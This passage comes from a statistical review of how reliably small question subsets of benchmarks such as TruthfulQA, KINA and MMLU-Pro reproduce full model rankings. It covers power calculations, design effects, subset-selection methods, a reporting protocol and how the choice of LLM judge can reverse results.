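Sampling much less than half of the questions is still the right choice for someone who wants to know whether a smaller run would have reproduced the full ranking. But a correlation between rankings means little unless the share of questions sampled is also reported. This applies to the *Benchmark²* score too, since large samples have many questions in common.

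### Rankings on TruthfulQA

The most direct evidence on truthfulness comes from Namjoo and colleagues, who ranked 14 open models, from the very small distilgpt2 to Qwen2.5-14B, on the binary version of TruthfulQA. They drew 50 random sets of 476 question pairs from the 790 and compared the ranking from each set with the ranking from all 790. Rho averaged 0.961, with a standard deviation of 0.034, and tau averaged 0.910. They also report a range of 0.812 to 0.999, which must be for rho because the highest possible tau below 1 with 14 models is about 0.995.

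A tau of 0.910 means that a typical draw reversed the order of about 4 of the 91 model pairs. Each draw contained 60% of the bank, so it moved the score gap between two models by only about 0.8 of that gap's standard error on a full run. A new set of 790 questions would therefore probably reverse somewhat more pairs. Tau would also have been lower on the same questions if the fourteen models had been similar in strength.

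The random draws are a good baseline for judging other subsets, and Namjoo and colleagues used them to judge their cleaned version of the benchmark. That version also has 476 pairs, selected to remove surface cues to the right answer, and its ranking has a rho of 0.915 with the full benchmark's. 8% of the random sets of the same size had a lower rho, so the selection changed the ranking about as much as an unlucky draw would have.

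Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, ranked methods instead of models. Most of the methods are forms of debate, in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers before a majority vote. The forms differ in which copies criticize each other, such as all of them (a clique) or only neighbours in a ring. Their own method, PEAR, chooses the critics again in each round. They ran most of their experiments on open models with 200 questions per benchmark, then reran seven methods with two of the models on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. Rho between the 200-question and 817-question rankings was 0.893 for both models.

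| Rank | Qwen2.5-14B, 200 questions | Qwen2.5-14B, 817 questions | Llama-3.1-8B, 200 questions | Llama-3.1-8B, 817 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PEAR | PEAR | PEAR | PEAR |
| 2 | Clique | Clique | Clique | Clique |
| 3 | Ring | Star | Chain | Ring |
| 4 | Chain | Ring | Star | Chain |
| 5 | Star | Chain | Ring | Star |
| 6 | Self-consistency | Self-consistency | Self-consistency | Self-consistency |
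| 7 | Single answer | Single answer | Single answer | Single answer |

The top two and bottom two methods kept their places, and only the ring, chain and star changed order. For each model, two of the three pairs among these methods reversed, which gives a tau of −0.33 for these three. A reader who used the 200-question results to choose between a ring and a star would have chosen wrongly with either model.

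Feng and colleagues report a p value of .007 for each correlation and conclude that their small-sample results are not an artefact of the questions they chose. The p value tests whether the two rankings are unrelated. That was unlikely from the start, because one set of questions is part of the other and the methods' scores range from 71 to 87% on the full set. The results support PEAR's first place, which it kept in all four comparisons, including two on a mathematics benchmark, but not the order of the methods in the middle. Each correlation also comes from a single draw, so it cannot show how much a different 200 questions would have changed the ranking.

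### A leader that wins 926 draws out of 1,000

*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) compared seven open models under three prompts, for a total of 21 configurations. It combined scores from four benchmarks using fixed weights: 40% for GSM8K (school mathematics), 30% for the easier levels of MATH (competition mathematics), 20% for ARC-Challenge (science questions) and 10% for TruthfulQA's MC1 questions.

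They had results on 500 questions for each benchmark except MATH, which had only 238 at those levels. In each of 1,000 draws, they took 238 of the 500 questions from each of the other three benchmarks, left MATH unchanged and recalculated every weighted score. All configurations got the same questions. The leading configurations were:

| Configuration | Score on the larger set | Standard deviation between draws | Draws won |
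|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, zero-shot | 76.5% | 0.8 points | 926 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, few-shot | 74.9% | 0.9 points | 72 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, zero-shot | 73.9% | 0.9 points | 2 |

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while the few-shot prompt adds worked examples with reasoning. The rankings from the draws had an average rank correlation (rho) of 0.985 with the ranking on a fixed set of 238 questions per benchmark.

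On that fixed set, the leader was 1.8 points ahead of the runner-up. Manik and Wang tested the gap with a paired permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each item's difference many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one. The p value was .213, or .853 after Holm's correction. A configuration can win 93% of draws while its lead has a p value of .85, and three steps account for most of the difference between the two numbers.

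1. The leader lost 74 of 1,000 draws, or 7.4%. The draws contained nearly half of the items, so this share is roughly comparable to a one-sided p value for the larger set. A two-sided test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, which doubles it to about .15. Winning 926 draws would therefore not have passed a 5% test even without any correction.
2. The permutation test used 238 questions per benchmark instead of 500, and it let the MATH results vary as well. Its raw p value is .213.
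3. The family had seven comparisons, and this p value was the fourth smallest, so Holm's correction multiplied it by four.

The second step also explains why the scores seem so steady between draws. Bootstrapping the fixed set gives the leader's score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Keeping MATH unchanged lowers that to about 1.1, and drawing without replacement from only 500 questions lowers it further to about 0.8.

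Manik and Wang point out that the two results measure different things. Choosing a different 238 of the same 500 questions would rarely have changed the winner, but it is much less certain that the leader would stay ahead on new questions. The adjusted p value of .85 does not mean there is an 85% probability that the two configurations are equally good.

The average score over many random draws should match the score on the set they come from. It does for the top two configurations, but for Gemma-4-E2B with the few-shot prompt, the average is 69.8% and the score on the larger set is 69.3%. With 1,000 draws, chance would explain a difference of less than a tenth of a point, so the two calculations probably used slightly different data. This probably doesn't affect the first-place counts.

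The draws provide little information about truthfulness because TruthfulQA has a weight of 10%, so a ten-point change on it moves the combined score by one point. By the usual variance formula, GSM8K accounts for about 84% of the variance in the leader's score between draws, and TruthfulQA for about 7%. Which model leads also depends on the weights. If all four benchmarks count equally, the few-shot Gemma-4-E4B leads on the larger set by 0.2 points, and it also leads if TruthfulQA counts most.

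On TruthfulQA alone, the ranking was less settled at the top. These are the four best configurations, after Manik and Wang had shuffled the answer options:

| Configuration | 238 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, few-shot | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, few-shot | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, zero-shot | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, zero-shot | 61.8% | 60.2% |

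The few-shot Gemma-4-E4B leads by eight questions on the smaller set and trails by four on the larger one. The overall leader is fourth in both. But across all 21 configurations, the two TruthfulQA rankings have a rho of 0.99. Twelve configurations scored about 20% or less, mostly because they gave no readable answer to more than three-quarters of the questions, and no draw of questions would move them near the top. Among the four best configurations, tau is 0.67.

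### Rankings on other benchmarks

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, tested 42 models on KINA, a set of 899 difficult questions from 261 fields. They drew 1,000 subsamples at each of three sizes, stratified by discipline, and looked only at the ten best models. Leaving out the other 32 makes this a stricter test than a correlation over the whole leaderboard. In what they call a preliminary run, the results were:

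| Share of items kept | Average tau | Pairs reversed, out of 45 | First place kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.93 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.7 | 100% |

Much of the improvement down the table comes automatically from keeping more items. The first row is the informative one because half-size draws move a gap by about its full-run standard error. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.25 points and loses first place in 6% of those draws, equivalent to a two-sided p value of roughly .1. Jin and colleagues warn against relying on gaps below about two points. Their retention figure suggests a stricter limit, perhaps three or four points, because even the 3.25-point lead would narrowly miss the 95% level.

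*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared fewer models and found higher agreement between rankings. It tests how well models recognize harmful content, using about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks. With about 100 items from each, the ranking of models by F1 score (which combines missed harmful content and false alarms) had a rho of at least 0.99 with the full ranking.

The main ranking has only five models, with F1 scores of 0.824, 0.793, 0.733, 0.639 and 0.443. Even the closest two are about 0.03 apart, so a stable order is expected. A ranking of the same models by calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, needed about 150 items per benchmark to reach a rho of 0.95. Two of the models have almost the same calibration error, 0.195 and 0.197. If the order of those two were random and the others never moved, the average rho would be exactly 0.95.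 Both rankings use the same items and models, and the spacing of the scores is enough to explain the difference in stability.

Stratified sampling seems to help somewhat. Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026) counted the settings in which a sampling method was both stable across random seeds and faithful to the full benchmark. Random sampling met both conditions in 45.8% of settings and stratified sampling in 55.6%. Both conditions are necessary because a fixed subset, such as *TriEval*'s 60 questions, is perfectly stable but may not be faithful.

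The studies are easier to compare alongside the movement that each design allows:

| What was ranked | Items kept | Movement of a gap, in full-run standard errors | Agreement | First place kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models on TruthfulQA | 476 of 790 | 0.81 | tau 0.91, rho 0.96 | Not reported |
| 7 methods on TruthfulQA, one draw for each of two models | 200 of 817 | 1.76 | tau 0.81, rho 0.89 | Both times |
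| 21 configurations on four benchmarks | 238 of 500 on three, all on the fourth | At most 1.05 | rho 0.99 with a fixed 238-item set | 93% |
| Ten best models on KINA | Half of 899 | 1.00 | tau 0.89 | 94% |
| 5 models on Safety-Flag | About half of 1,400 | 1.00 | rho at least 0.99 | Not reported |

The two highest correlations come from the rankings with the widest spread of scores, so they are not evidence that those benchmarks have better questions.

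### Rank intervals and differences between subjects

A rank correlation describes the ranking as a whole, but readers usually want to know how reliable one model's rank is. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) address this with rank intervals, which give each model a range of plausible ranks. One way to construct them is to compare every pair of models, correcting for the number of comparisons. A model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better than it. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

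If only the one-point gaps in the toy ranking are undecided, A and B both get the interval 1–2, C gets 3, and D and E get 4–5. These intervals show at once which places are uncertain, and adding five weak models would not make the top look any more settled. (The correction for extra comparisons could even widen the intervals.)

The same calculation on the five best configurations in Manik and Wang's weighted ranking gives the leader a possible rank of first to fourth. After Holm's correction, the leader is significantly better than only one of the other four. It won 926 of 1,000 draws, but the range of ranks is the safer guide to how it would do on new questions.

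Neuhof and Benjamini also count variation between subjects as part of a ranking's uncertainty. A model may lead because of a few subjects, and a benchmark with other subjects might reverse that lead. On KINA, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 overall and by 21 points in history, but trails it by 16 points in agronomy.

The published scores by discipline allow a rough calculation. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, in fourth place, is 4.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.5, in eighth. By the two-point rule, that gap is well resolved. Doubao leads in eight of the twelve disciplines and trails in four. If every discipline counts equally, its average lead is 4.0 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points across disciplines. The standard error is then 7.5/√12, or 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +8.8. Some of the variation between disciplines is noise, because history and philosophy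 have only 13 questions each. Still, the order of these two models is less certain for knowledge in general than for this mix of disciplines.

Stratified subsampling cannot show how much a ranking depends on the mix of subjects, because every draw has the same mix. Keeping the mix fixed helps when the goal is to reproduce the full question bank's ranking with fewer questions. To claim that one model is more truthful than another across topics, an evaluator should also check how much the gap between them varies by category. On TruthfulQA, this requires merging the smallest categories first.

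## What a few hundred questions can support

An evaluator testing whether a method makes a model more truthful should choose the number of questions before running the test. That number depends on the smallest score gap worth detecting and on how often the method is expected to change whether an answer is scored as truthful. A few hundred questions are usually too few to detect the gaps in dispute on TruthfulQA, and the full question set is often too small as well.

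### How many items a significant gap needs

Suppose one configuration is better than another by δ on the wider population of questions, and the two disagree on a share d of the items. The observed gap then varies around δ with a standard error of about √(d/n). (The full formula subtracts δ² from d, which makes little difference for small gaps.) A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of runs, the observed gap will be higher than δ minus 0.84 standard errors. A significant result in 80% of runs, known as 80% power, therefore requires δ to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring δ = 2.80 √(d/n) and rearranging gives

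n = 7.84 d / δ²

If the configurations disagree on 20% of items, a gap of 10 points needs about 157 items, a gap of 5 points needs 627, and a gap of 3 points needs 1,742, more than twice as many as TruthfulQA has. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items. Turned round, the formula gives the smallest gap, in points, that a run of a given size will detect with 80% power:

| Discordant items | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 | n = 500 | n = 817 |
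|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 14% | 10.5 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 15.3 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 17.7 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 6.2 |

In Sun's comparison, self-critique and temperature 0.3 each disagree with greedy decoding on about 14% of items, and TRACE-LD does on about 20%. If self-critique's real advantage were the 3.1 points Sun measured, a new set of 817 questions would give a significant result only about two times in three, and 80% power would take about 1,140 questions. At the same power, detecting a real gap of 2.0 points for TRACE-LD would take about 4,000 questions, and detecting a gap of 1.0 point for temperature 0.3 would take about 11,400. The fact-checker prompt's interval implies that it disagrees with greedy decoding on about 28% of items, and at that rate 60 questions are enough to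 detect a gap of 19 points.

These figures only show the scale of the problem. An evaluator planning a run should base the calculation on the smallest gap that would matter in practice, not on an observed gap. Observed gaps are noisy, and one that prompts a follow-up tends to overestimate the true gap.

The discordant share is harder to guess in advance. For two configurations with the same pass rate p, it is 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their item results. At a pass rate of 61%, about 14% of items are discordant if the correlation is 0.7, and 26% if it is 0.45, which Kotawala found between two neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro. Two different models will therefore usually need more items than two versions of one model. Running the configurations on separate samples of questions is like setting r to zero, which raises the effective share to 48%. Each configuration then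 needs more than twice as many items as it would with a 20% share.

An evaluator who only wants to know which configuration would win on the full bank needs fewer items, because the finite-population correction applies. If n₀ is the number from the formula above and N is the number of questions in the full bank, the corrected number is n₀ / (1 + n₀/N). On TruthfulQA, with 20% discordant items, that is about 355 items for a 5-point gap and 556 for a 3-point gap. The 556-item run would show that one configuration leads on these 817 questions but would not support a claim about truthfulness in general.

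Small runs also exaggerate the gaps they detect. With 200 questions, 20% of them discordant, the standard error is 3.2 points, so only gaps of at least 6.2 points are significant. If the real gap is 3 points, about 16% of runs will reach significance, and all of those will show a gap more than twice the real one. When researchers try many methods on 200 questions and write up the significant ones, the reported gains will probably shrink on a larger set.

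### Ordering two models correctly is an easier task

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used a more lenient test. They measured the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD), which is the smallest gap between two models' scores on a full benchmark at which a small subset of it orders them correctly at least 80% of the time.

They used stored results from up to 470 models on the MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA benchmarks. In each of 50 trials, they took a random half of the benchmark's questions. They also split the models into a source group, whose results a selection method could use to choose questions, and a target group. They then chose 10 to 1,000 questions from that half and compared every pair of target models on the chosen questions and on the whole half. Finally, they sorted the pairs by score gap, in steps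 of half a point, and found the smallest gap at which at least 80% of pairs kept their order.

Random sampling had an MDAD of 20 points with 10 questions from MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, it had an MDAD of 6.3 points with 50 questions and 4.4 with 100. At around 250 questions, every method tested had an MDAD of 2 points or less on the three larger benchmarks, and random sampling did about as well as the methods that choose questions deliberately.

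On GPQA, the same happened at 200 questions, but that result is less impressive because each half of GPQA has only 224.

The MDAD is 2 points with 250 questions, while the power table shows that 300 questions cannot detect a gap smaller than 5 points, because the two use different standards. The MDAD requires the observed gap to have the right sign 80% of the time, which takes a real gap of 0.84 standard errors, whereas a significant result 80% of the time takes 2.80. Meeting the second standard for the same real gap therefore requires a standard error 3.3 times smaller and, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, 11 times as many questions. If 20% of questions are discordant, about 350 random questions from a very large benchmark would order two models 2 points apart correctly 80% of the time, but showing that the gap is real would take about 3,900.

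On TruthfulQA, the finite-population correction widens the difference further, because it applies to the full-bank order but not to a claim about other questions:

| Items drawn | Gap for the right full-bank order in 80% of draws (points) | Gap for a significant result in 80% of runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 817 | 0 | 4.4 |

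A gap of 0.84 standard errors is weak evidence. An observed gap of that size has a p value of .40, and if the true gap were that size, the worse model would score higher in one run in five.

The formula 0.84 √(d/n), where d is the share of questions on which two models disagree and n is the number of questions, fits the MMLU-Pro figures for 50 and 100 questions if d is about 28%. At 250 questions, the same d gives an MDAD of 2.8 points, somewhat above what Yauney and colleagues found. Models with nearly equal scores probably disagree less often than that, since many of them are fine-tuned from the same base model. If they disagree on 14% of the 250 questions, the MDAD is 2.0 points.

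MDAD starts from a known gap on the full benchmark, but someone with only a subset doesn't know that gap. An MDAD of 2 points therefore doesn't mean that an observed 2-point lead is 80% likely to be in the right direction. When most methods make little difference, a small lead on a small sample is weak evidence that a method is better. For example, if the real gaps between methods are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 200-item run has a standard error of 3.2 points, a method with an observed 2-point lead has only a 63% chance of really being better.

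The number of comparisons a subset gets right also depends on which models are compared. Yauney and colleagues looked separately at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. Most scored between 27 and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were 5 points or less apart. With 25 questions, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, so none could order those pairs reliably. Most methods needed 1,000 questions to bring the MDAD down to 2 points, four times as many as for the mixed group of models, and 21% of the pairs were 2 points or less apart. The estimate is probably noisy with only 32 models, but it is a reason not to treat 250 questions as a general threshold.

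The same analysis explains why the top model in a ranking often keeps its place when models in the middle do not. Among these 8B models, the leader was more than 5 points from two-thirds of the others, while a model in the middle was more than 5 points from only a third.

### Which claims 200 to 500 items can bear

For a model that passes about 61% of items, and a comparison with 20% discordant items, the precision of a run is roughly:

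| Claim | 200 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| A score on the full TruthfulQA bank (95% interval) | ±5.9 points | ±2.7 points |
| A score on the wider population (95% interval) | ±6.8 points | ±4.3 points |
| One configuration is better (80% power) | Gap of 8.9 points | Gap of 5.6 points |
| Two configurations are equivalent (80% power if they really are equal) | Margin of 9.3 points | Margin of 5.9 points |

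A few hundred questions are enough to estimate a model's score to within several points, detect a large improvement, and roughly order models whose scores differ widely, such as the 14 that Namjoo and colleagues ranked. But ranking decoding methods that differ by 1 to 3 points requires far more questions than TruthfulQA has.

The last row of the table uses two one-sided tests. If there is no real gap, both tests succeed 80% of the time when the margin is 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, so n = 8.56 d / margin². Showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 4,300 items. Equivalence is therefore at least as hard to show as a significant difference of the same size.

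Claims about individual categories need more questions than claims about the overall score. A proportional draw of 200 includes only about 13 health questions, and the whole bank has 55. With 20% discordant items, TruthfulQA's 64 law questions are enough to detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. Detecting a 10-point gap in each of the 38 categories would take 157 questions per category, or about 6,000 in all. A claim that a method helps more with health than with law needs still more questions, because it compares two noisy gaps. Detecting a 10-point difference between the method's effects in the two categories would take about 314 questions in each.

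Improvements are harder to detect in strong models. Going from 60% to 80% and going from 95% to 97.5% both halve the number of failures. Detecting the first improvement takes about 60 items if the two models disagree on 30% of them, while detecting the second takes about 630, even if the models disagree on only 5%. In a run of 200 items, a model that passes 95% fails about ten, and those ten contain nearly all the information about how it could be better. A benchmark that most models nearly solve needs either many more questions or harder ones.

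### When items share a source

All of these calculations assume that a model's results on different items are independent. But benchmarks often contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or many variants of one template, and a model that passes one item in a group is more likely to pass the others.

Suppose a sample has m items from each source, and the results on two items from the same source have a correlation of ρ. Each item then shares some of its variation with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

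1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally precise.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this classical formula predicts the precision of real evaluations. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and generates many variants of each. A small mathematics model attempted them, and Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates:

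| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The intervals in the last column treat all 100 problems as independent, so they stayed about equally wide while the scores varied more and more. The estimated correlation within templates was 0.74. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

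The simple formula predicted that the standard deviation for ten templates would be 2.8 times that for 100, but it was 3.5 times as large. The 100-template draw used a large share of the available templates, so its scores varied less than the formula predicts. With a finite-population correction for this, Qiu's prediction was within 1% of the measured ratio at the median.

Drawing questions from shared sources reduces precision less when questions from the same source have little in common. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and the correlation ρ within repositories was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much precision as about 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu could predict this loss of precision from the public results of ten earlier systems, and results from three systems worked nearly as well. An evaluator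 can therefore get a usable estimate of ρ from other models' stored results before testing a new model.

Correcting the intervals afterwards is harder. A bootstrap that resamples whole sources should account for the correlation between tasks from the same source, but one or two sources contain almost no information about how much sources differ. With 40 tasks from two repositories, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did.

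TruthfulQA has no labels for shared sources, though some of its questions test closely related misconceptions. Suppose its questions came in families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. The design effect for the full bank would be 2.5, and the standard error for the wider population would rise from 1.7 to 2.7 points. The standard error for a random draw of 200 would rise less, from 3.4 to 4.0 points, because each question would have on average only 0.73 other members of its family in the draw. The standard deviation of such draws around the full-bank score would stay at 3.0 points, so repeatedly drawing individual questions would not reveal the families.

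In a paired comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the item-by-item differences, which may be much lower than the correlation between scores. ρ can still be large when a study increases its item count by adding versions of the same questions. For example, 200 questions asked in five languages produce 1,000 answers but not 1,000 independent items, so the evaluator should resample the 200 questions and keep all five versions of each together.

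Qiu also warns that the design effect will fit any grouping that explains variance. Treating the subject and difficulty groups of a mathematics benchmark as sources gave a good prediction, but the extra variance disappeared once every draw had the same mix of groups. On TruthfulQA, the evaluator should therefore stratify by category before looking for correlation within categories.

### Chosen subsets and random ones

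Two hundred well-chosen questions might give more precise scores than 200 random ones, and researchers have tried selecting questions this way since at least 2024. As Yauney and colleagues describe it, the Anchor Points method groups questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, then takes the central question from each group and weights it by the group's size. The tinyBenchmarks method does something similar, but first uses item response theory, the statistical theory behind standardized tests, to estimate how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Perlitz and colleagues (2024) instead designed Flash-HELM to give more questions to models near the top of the ranking, and observed that even a small subset of questions often identifies the best models.

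In the later *metabench* paper, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used item-by-item results from more than 5,000 models to shorten six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. They first searched 10,000 random 350-question subsets of each benchmark for a good one. Next they fitted an item response model in which the chance f of passing item i is a logistic function of a_i θ − b_i. Here θ is the model's ability, b_i sets the item's difficulty, and a_i sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. An item's information is a_i² f(1 − f), so it is most informative about models that have a middling chance of passing it. They divided the range of abilities into bands and kept the most informative item for each band.

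This left 154 TruthfulQA questions. A regression then predicted each model's full score from its results on them, with a typical (root mean square) error of 1.56 points on models not used in the selection. A plain percentage score on 154 random questions would typically be off by about 3.5 points. Most of that improvement comes from the regression, which is fitted to thousands of models' results and so can correct for a subset being easier or harder than the whole benchmark. Kipnis and colleagues also fitted a regression to each of 10,000 random subsets of 154 questions, and the best had an error of 1.70 points. With 350 questions, the errors were 0.97 points for their method and 1.05 for the best random subset.

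Using results from all six shortened benchmarks reduced the TruthfulQA error to 1.10 points. But the six together contain 858 questions, so someone who only wants a TruthfulQA score could avoid this error by running all 817 TruthfulQA questions instead.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SparseEval*, trained a small neural network to predict the full score from the chosen questions. Their method repeatedly replaces the question that contributes least to the prediction with the one most closely related to the remaining errors. On TruthfulQA, its average error was 1.76 points with only 20 questions. Anchor Points had an error of 3.2 points with 20 questions and the tinyBenchmarks estimator 4.5, but both were down to about 1.7 to 1.8 points with 100. A random sample would be off by about 9 points on average with 20 questions and 3.7 with 100.

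The results look very different when there are few earlier models to learn from. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, gave every method the results of just five models and tested it on 20 others. The average errors on TruthfulQA, in points, were:

| Method | 16 items | 41 items | 82 items | 163 items | 409 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 8.33 | 5.12 | 3.52 | 2.35 | 1.17 |
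| BestRand | 6.34 | 3.85 | 2.60 | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 6.21 | 4.50 | 3.03 | 2.27 | 1.26 |
| Anchor Points | 7.15 | 7.81 | 4.81 | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| SparseEval (neural network) | 9.21 | 10.38 | 9.66 | 9.72 | 9.52 |

SparseEval's error stayed near 10 points however many questions it used, because five models are far too few to train its neural network. At 409 questions, only two selection methods did better than random sampling. They were BestRand, which Ling and colleagues designed, and ZipBench, which had an error of 1.13 points.

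BestRand is a small change to random sampling. It runs five "probe" models on a random pool four times the size of the final subset, or on the whole benchmark if that is smaller. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the probe models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. At 163 questions, this reduced the average error by 30% compared with random sampling, making the subset about as accurate as 277 random questions. The probe models have to give about 3,260 answers in total, so unless their results are already stored, the method only saves work once about 29 models have been tested.

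These methods mainly improve the scores, not the comparisons. Ling and colleagues show that much of the error in a random subset is common to all the models. If a draw happens to contain easy questions, every model scores too high. When the correlation between models' results is ρ and each score has a standard deviation of σ, the average error of M models has a standard deviation of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

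which never falls below σ√ρ, however many models the evaluator tests. BestRand removes part of this common error by avoiding draws that are unusually easy or hard. But an error that raises all scores equally doesn't change their order. On TruthfulQA, BestRand's average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.967, compared with 0.966 for plain random sampling. Running both configurations on the same items already removes the common error from a comparison, at no cost.

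Choosing questions also has risks that random sampling avoids. When Ling and colleagues used older models to choose questions and newer ones to test the choice, tinyBenchmarks had an average error of 2.27 points across benchmarks, compared with 2.01 for random sampling and 1.73 for BestRand. A small fixed subset is also easier to train on, deliberately or not. Kipnis and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on one version of metabench. The models' scores rose by 6 to 8 points on that version, but by only 0 to 3 on a second version with different questions. The usual standard errors don't apply to a chosen subset, because its questions are not a random sample. The error has to be estimated on models that weren't used to choose the questions, and even that estimate may not hold for a new decoding method, which can change a model's answers in ways that differences between earlier models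 don't predict.

A deliberately chosen subset of questions is worth the effort when tracking many versions of a model on fewer than 100 questions each, provided plenty of earlier results exist. A stratified random sample is simpler and about as good for comparing two methods on 200 or more TruthfulQA questions, as long as both methods answer the same ones. Ling and colleagues recommend using the full benchmark for final results where possible, which it usually is with only 817 short questions.

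### A short reporting protocol

Readers can judge a subsampled result if the evaluator reports the following. The example compares self-critique with greedy decoding in Sun's stored results, using simple random draws of 200 items. Its figures are the formulas' predictions.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Items per draw (n) and bank size (N), with the benchmark version and scoring rule | 200 of 817; original free-text version; share of answers marked truthful |
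| Strata and allocation | None; with strata, the number of items from each |
| Number of draws (K), seeds and saved item lists | 1,000 draws; one seed and one list of row numbers per draw |
| Each cell's score and its standard deviation between draws; any range together with K | Greedy decoding 61.1%, self-critique 64.1%; standard deviations of 3.0 and 2.9 points; average range of about 7 points for K = 5 |
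| Wins, losses and a paired interval for each comparison, and the population it covers | 68 wins and 43 losses on all 817 items; +3.1 points, 95% interval +0.5 to +5.6, for the wider population |
| Number of comparisons and any correction | Three comparisons; p = .022, or .066 after Holm's correction |
| Tie rule, fixed before the run, and how often the order changed | Tied if the 95% interval contains zero; order reversed in 7% of draws and exactly equal in 4% |
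| Smallest gap the design could detect with 80% power | 7.4 points with 200 items, 3.7 with 817 |

An evaluator who ran only one subsample can't fill in the entries about repeated draws but can report the paired interval for that run. If the gap on the 200 items were also 3.1 points, the interval would run from about −2 to +8. Publishing the item-by-item results takes almost no effort and lets readers recalculate every other entry under their own rules.

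## Errors that resampling the questions cannot reveal

Suppose people would pass 60% of method A's answers on TruthfulQA and 56% of method B's. An LLM judge agrees with them about A but passes 64% of B's answers, with the same 8-point excess in every category. If the methods disagree on 14% of the items, the judge scores B above A in about 95% of random draws of 200 items and in practically all draws of 500. Each score moves by about 3 points between draws of 200, just as it would with a perfect judge. Resampling therefore cannot reveal that A is the better method, because every draw contains the same 8-point error.

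A judge that scored both methods 8 points too high would not have changed their order, and resampling the questions would not reveal that error either.

### One set of answers, three judges

Sun's original marks came from Llama-3.3-70B. Sun later gave the same stored answers, with the same rubric, to two other judges:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | Self-critique | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
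|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | 53.6% | +2.7 | +0.1 to +5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 35.5% | −3.9 | −6.5 to −1.5 |

(In a separate run, Qwen-235B gave the greedy answers 50.6%.)

The greedy score is 22 points lower with the last judge than with the first, a gap about seven times the standard deviation between draws of 200 items. Self-critique also goes from leading in 89% of draws of 200 with Llama's marks to trailing in about 95% with Astra's. An evaluator with only one of these sets of marks would see a fairly stable result and have no reason to suspect that the other set reverses it.

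An answer must be marked both truthful and informative, and Llama's and Astra's marks differed mainly on truthfulness. Self-critique raised the truthfulness score by 3.5 points with Llama as the judge and lowered it by 3.4 with Astra. The informativeness score rose by 0.2 points with Llama and fell by 1.0 with Astra.

The disagreement was also concentrated in the longer answers. The program that produced the answers allowed 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first answer and 256 for the revision. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stopped in mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. Sun split the revisions by whether they had fewer or more words than the first answer:

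| Revisions | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-235B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 shorter ones | −1.0 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| 408 longer ones | +7.1 | +4.2 | −7.4 |

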